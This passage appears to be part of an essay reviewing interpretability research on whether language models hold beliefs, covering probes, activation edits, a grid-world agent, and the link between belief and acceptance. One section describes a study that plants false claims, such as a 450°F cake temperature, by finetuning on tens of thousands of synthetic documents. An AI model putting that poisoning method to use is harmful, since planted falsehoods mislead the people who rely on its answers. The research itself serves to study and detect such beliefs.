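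Across 300 factual questions with no false claim in the prompt, the median score was 0.45 for Google's Gemma 3 27B and 0.61 for Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt asserted the false answer, the scores fell to −0.35 and 0.21. When the prompt mentioned that answer in a harmless sentence, such as "New York is a city", they fell only to 0.34 and 0.49, so most of the effect came from the claim rather than the words. The scores fell further when the prompt attributed the claim to an encyclopedia than when it attributed the claim to an anonymous Reddit post.

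The researchers then took the answer the model had not chosen and strengthened it by adding activations in which they had found that answer. This moved the model toward it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer strengthened, compared with 50% expected by chance. They counted any shift toward that answer as a success, even if the model still gave its original one. But they also found that the edits could switch the final answer without changing the written reasoning, and that adding noise or unrelated activations had no similar effect.

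They conclude that belief formation drives action selection. The evidence supports this under their definitions, but they define an action as a final answer and a belief as a representation that guides the response, whether or not the model takes it to be true. Some of their prompts ordered the model to treat the user as authoritative. A model that obeys may answer "New York" without believing it, as a student might give the answer a teacher wants. We would learn more about belief if the same edit also changed which airport the model chose for a trip to the French capital.

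Another of their experiments is relevant to whether we can trust models' reports about themselves. They showed each model examples labeled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant an answer had been in its activations. They didn't explain the labels, but asked the model to label new cases. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time on the factual questions, where guessing would give 33%. Each model also predicted its own labels better than the other model's. When the researchers inserted activations for the false answer, Gemma labeled that answer's dominance as high in 47% of cases, up from 17%. The text it read had not changed, so what people write about their minds can't by itself explain the difference.

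### Decoded beliefs and actions in a grid world

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as an agent that had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. At each step, the text showed the whole grid and whether the agent had the key. The agent then reasoned about what to do and moved one cell. The team recorded 200 attempts, totaling 3,194 decisions.

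They used probes to estimate where the agent took itself to be, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To compare this decoded belief with the agent's actions, they also needed an estimate of what it wanted, so they inferred from its moves how much it valued each state of the game. If $V(a)$ is the inferred value of the state that action $a$ leads to, the gap between belief and action is

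$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[V(a')] - \mathbb{E}[V(a)]$$

where each average covers the states the agent might be in, weighted by the probabilities from the probes. For example, suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in one cell and a 20% chance that it is in another. Moving right is worth 1 from the first cell and 0 from the second, while moving up is worth 0 from the first and 1 from the second. Moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and moving up has one of 0.2. If the agent moves up, the gap is 0.6.

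The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the agent act without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The gap shrank even though the decoded belief became less precise. On states they had not seen in training, the probes identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterward.

The vaguer belief may explain part of the drop in the gap. If the probes in our example had given each cell a 50% chance, both moves would have had an expected value of 0.5, and the gap would have been zero whatever the agent did. The estimates of what the agent wanted were also rough. They correctly predicted its moves in new states 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four moves. The drop is therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes an agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs.

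The researchers also gave the agent the grid from one step and part of the reasoning from a different step, where it had made a different move. When they made it choose, it gave the move that reasoning had led to an average probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made from the grid 13% to 17%. Adding one sentence in favor of the agent's second choice also usually changed its preference, although less often when the agent was already confident.

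Editing activations had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. These edits targeted the agent's choice of move, not its representation of its location, so they don't show that it ignored its location. Okcu and colleagues also say that the activations they edited may still have played a causal role.

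*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested beliefs more directly, in games where players have to infer something hidden, such as an opponent's card. In four of five comparisons, probes of the model's activations recovered the hidden fact better than asking the model. The researchers then edited the activations, for example toward the opponent having a stronger card, and checked whether the model's choices moved closer to those it made when the opponent really had such a card. In repeated games with two actions, edits to the model's belief about the opponent's strategy had the expected effect in about 70% of trials. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, edits to the belief about the card worked only about half the time, no better than chance. Stating the belief in the prompt influenced the models' actions more strongly than editing the activations.

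So these agents responded more reliably to text than to edits of their activations. An edit may fail because the same information is also stored elsewhere in the network, so a failed edit isn't good evidence that an agent lacks the belief. The belief may also be partly in the text, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest about the notes an agent keeps. We can't tell from the transplant experiment whether it is, because reasoning about a grid contains both claims about where things are and plans to move. We could change only a sentence about where the key is and see whether the agent makes a new plan.

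All these experiments used models with downloadable weights, because companies don't let outside researchers see the activations of their closed models.

### Planting a false belief

We don't know which texts most of a model's apparent beliefs came from. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this problem by planting 24 false claims, one at a time. One was that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F, not 350°F. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents consistent with it, such as news articles and textbooks. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B further on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

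The researchers gave the resulting models tasks to which the planted claim was indirectly relevant. For the baking claim, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for commercial kitchens and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer according to what they actually believed. In addition, they had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Most planted claims held up well, but those that contradicted basic science did worse. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated it.

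Few people think that cakes need 450°F, so the model is unlikely to have learned its oven code from people who acted on that belief. It was trained on documents that stated the claim, and it used the claim in a different kind of task. However, the researchers based those documents on a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true. The description included some of the claim's consequences, so the model may have been trained on a few of the answers. Withholding the documents that mention a particular consequence would rule this out.

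Slocum and colleagues also used a standard truth probe to look inside the models. It usually classified the planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, except when the claims were blatantly wrong. They then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to find any difference between planted falsehoods and true statements. These probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as false reports of recent events. Even where the probes found a difference, the model may not have disbelieved the claim. The probes may have been responding to words expressing surprise, which were more common in the planted documents than in ordinary web pages.

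### Whose belief is it?

Even if researchers find a state in an agent that meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, it might represent what a person believes rather than what the agent believes. Representing people's beliefs can help a model predict what they will do, as Andreas argued about people who write text.

An internal state that represents where the person thinks a file is would usually be accurate, because people usually know where their files are. It could also be coherent and work for every kind of file, and the agent would use it to choose its next action. In most recordings, the person is right about where the file is, so a probe trained to read the file's actual location might instead have learned to read where the person thinks it is.

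*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (2026) suggests that what a character believes and what is really the case can be hard to separate inside a model, even when the model keeps track of both. When models answer questions about either, they seem to represent the answer itself, such as a color, in the same form, and to use a separate mechanism to select which one the question is about. In three models, the researchers located the part of the activations that carried the answer to questions about belief. Swapping this part during questions about reality moved the models' answers 87% to 95% of the way toward the swapped-in value. If a probe reads "archive" from a form that both kinds of answer share, we still don't know whose view of the file it has found.

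### Giving the person and the agent different information

We can separate the two by arranging for the person to be wrong. Suppose the agent has learned to copy Dana's recorded work. Dana leaves a spreadsheet in one of two folders and goes home. Overnight, a backup program either moves it to the other folder or leaves it alone, and writes the result in a log that only the agent reads. We choose at random where Dana leaves the file and whether the program moves it, so about half the time Dana is wrong about where it is. In the morning, we ask the agent to add figures to the spreadsheet and, separately, to predict where Dana would look for it.

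Researchers could train one probe to read the file's current location and another to read Dana's belief. Because the two vary independently, neither probe could succeed by reading the wrong one. They could then edit each state in turn. If Dana left the file in "reports" and it is now in "archive", we would expect:

| Edit to the agent's activations | Folder the agent opens if it acts on its own information | Folder the agent opens if it acts out Dana's belief |
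|---|---|---|
| None | "archive" | "reports" |
| Current location changed to "reports" | "reports" | "reports" |
| Dana's belief changed to "archive" | "archive" | "archive" |

An agent that acts on its own information should change folders only when researchers edit its representation of the file's current location, while an agent that acts out Dana's belief should do so only when they edit its representation of that belief. In both cases, the prediction of where Dana would look should change only when they edit the representation of Dana's belief. If the agent represents both locations in the same form, the researchers would have to make their edits where it processes the log and where it processes what Dana did.

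A skeptic could reply that an agent that passes is acting out the belief of an imaginary assistant who has read the log. On Andreas's view, the belief might belong to this simulated assistant rather than to the model as a whole. But the system that opens the folder would still be acting on a belief about where the file is.

Existing studies provide part of this test. In the poker games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, the opponent could see the card the model had to guess, so the model's uncertain estimate can't be a copy of the opponent's belief. Slocum and colleagues planted claims that few people believe, but a model could still attribute them to the documents' imaginary authors.

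### Why internal evidence needs behavior

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that looking inside a model isn't enough to identify its beliefs. One problem is that researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. In the Othello models, for example, probes that classified squares as "black" or "white" gave very different results from probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours".

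Their main worry is that a state that looks like a belief might be something else. Michael Bratman distinguished belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on whether or not you believe it. A lawyer might accept, for the purposes of a trial, that a client is innocent. What the lawyer accepts guides their actions, fits with other things they accept, and can be about any subject, so a representation of it could meet much the same conditions as a belief.

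Philosophers distinguish beliefs, which respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, from what we accept, which can depend on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore think that we have to observe a model in many situations before we can decide what its inner states are. In a comparison they borrow from neuroscience, someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never discover that birds fly. We need to know about flight before we can ask what feathers contribute to it. Friedman and Duede would answer many practical questions from behavior and leave open whether models have beliefs, though they don't reject research on models' inner workings.

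Slocum and colleagues also put false claims in a persuasive prompt instead of training the model on them. The standard truth probe again classified most of these claims as true, and the model used them in its tasks. But the model often gave them up when another model argued against them. The debate, unlike the probe, distinguished claims the model would defend from those it was merely going along with.

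### Does the gaming problem come back?

Behavior is weaker evidence of belief when an agent may have copied it from people. Internal evidence has the same weakness to some extent, because we need behavior to interpret what is inside the agent. People double-check things when a mistake would have serious consequences, and they change their minds when they see new evidence. Agents learn from text and recordings in which people do both, so they could also have copied these behaviors, which are meant to distinguish belief from acceptance.

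But an intervention compares the same agent with and without an edit to its internal state, keeping its training and prompt the same. If the agent opens "archive" without the edit and "reports" with it, the edit must explain the difference. The agent's training may explain why the edited state has that effect, and the state could still be part of a habit, such as a temporary record of which path to reuse.

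We can distinguish a belief from a habit by checking how many kinds of action depend on the state. Suppose the agent in the building with two rooms has learned that the box is in room A, and we edit the state that seems to represent this so that it represents room B. If the edit changes how the agent does all five tasks with the box, from fetching it to saying where it is, then the tasks depend on the same state. If the edit changes only how the agent fetches the box, the state probably belongs to a habit of fetching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edit makes the agent do all five tasks as if the box were in room B in 60% of trials if it has a shared state, and in 3% if it has separate habits. Seeing this result once would favor a shared state by a likelihood ratio of 20.

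We still need to look at behavior to judge whether the five changes are the right ones. But an agent that had copied five separate habits probably wouldn't show this pattern, so copying doesn't weaken the evidence in the way that causes the gaming problem.

The shared state might still be an acceptance rather than a belief. To test this, we could raise the stakes of a mistake without giving the agent new evidence, and use a probe to see whether the state changes. If the agent believes the box is in room A, it may check more carefully before it acts, but it should still represent the box as being there. If it has only accepted this, the state might weaken as the stakes rise. An agent that has copied people's habit of double-checking might also check more carefully, but that habit alone would give us no reason to expect its representation of the box's location to change.
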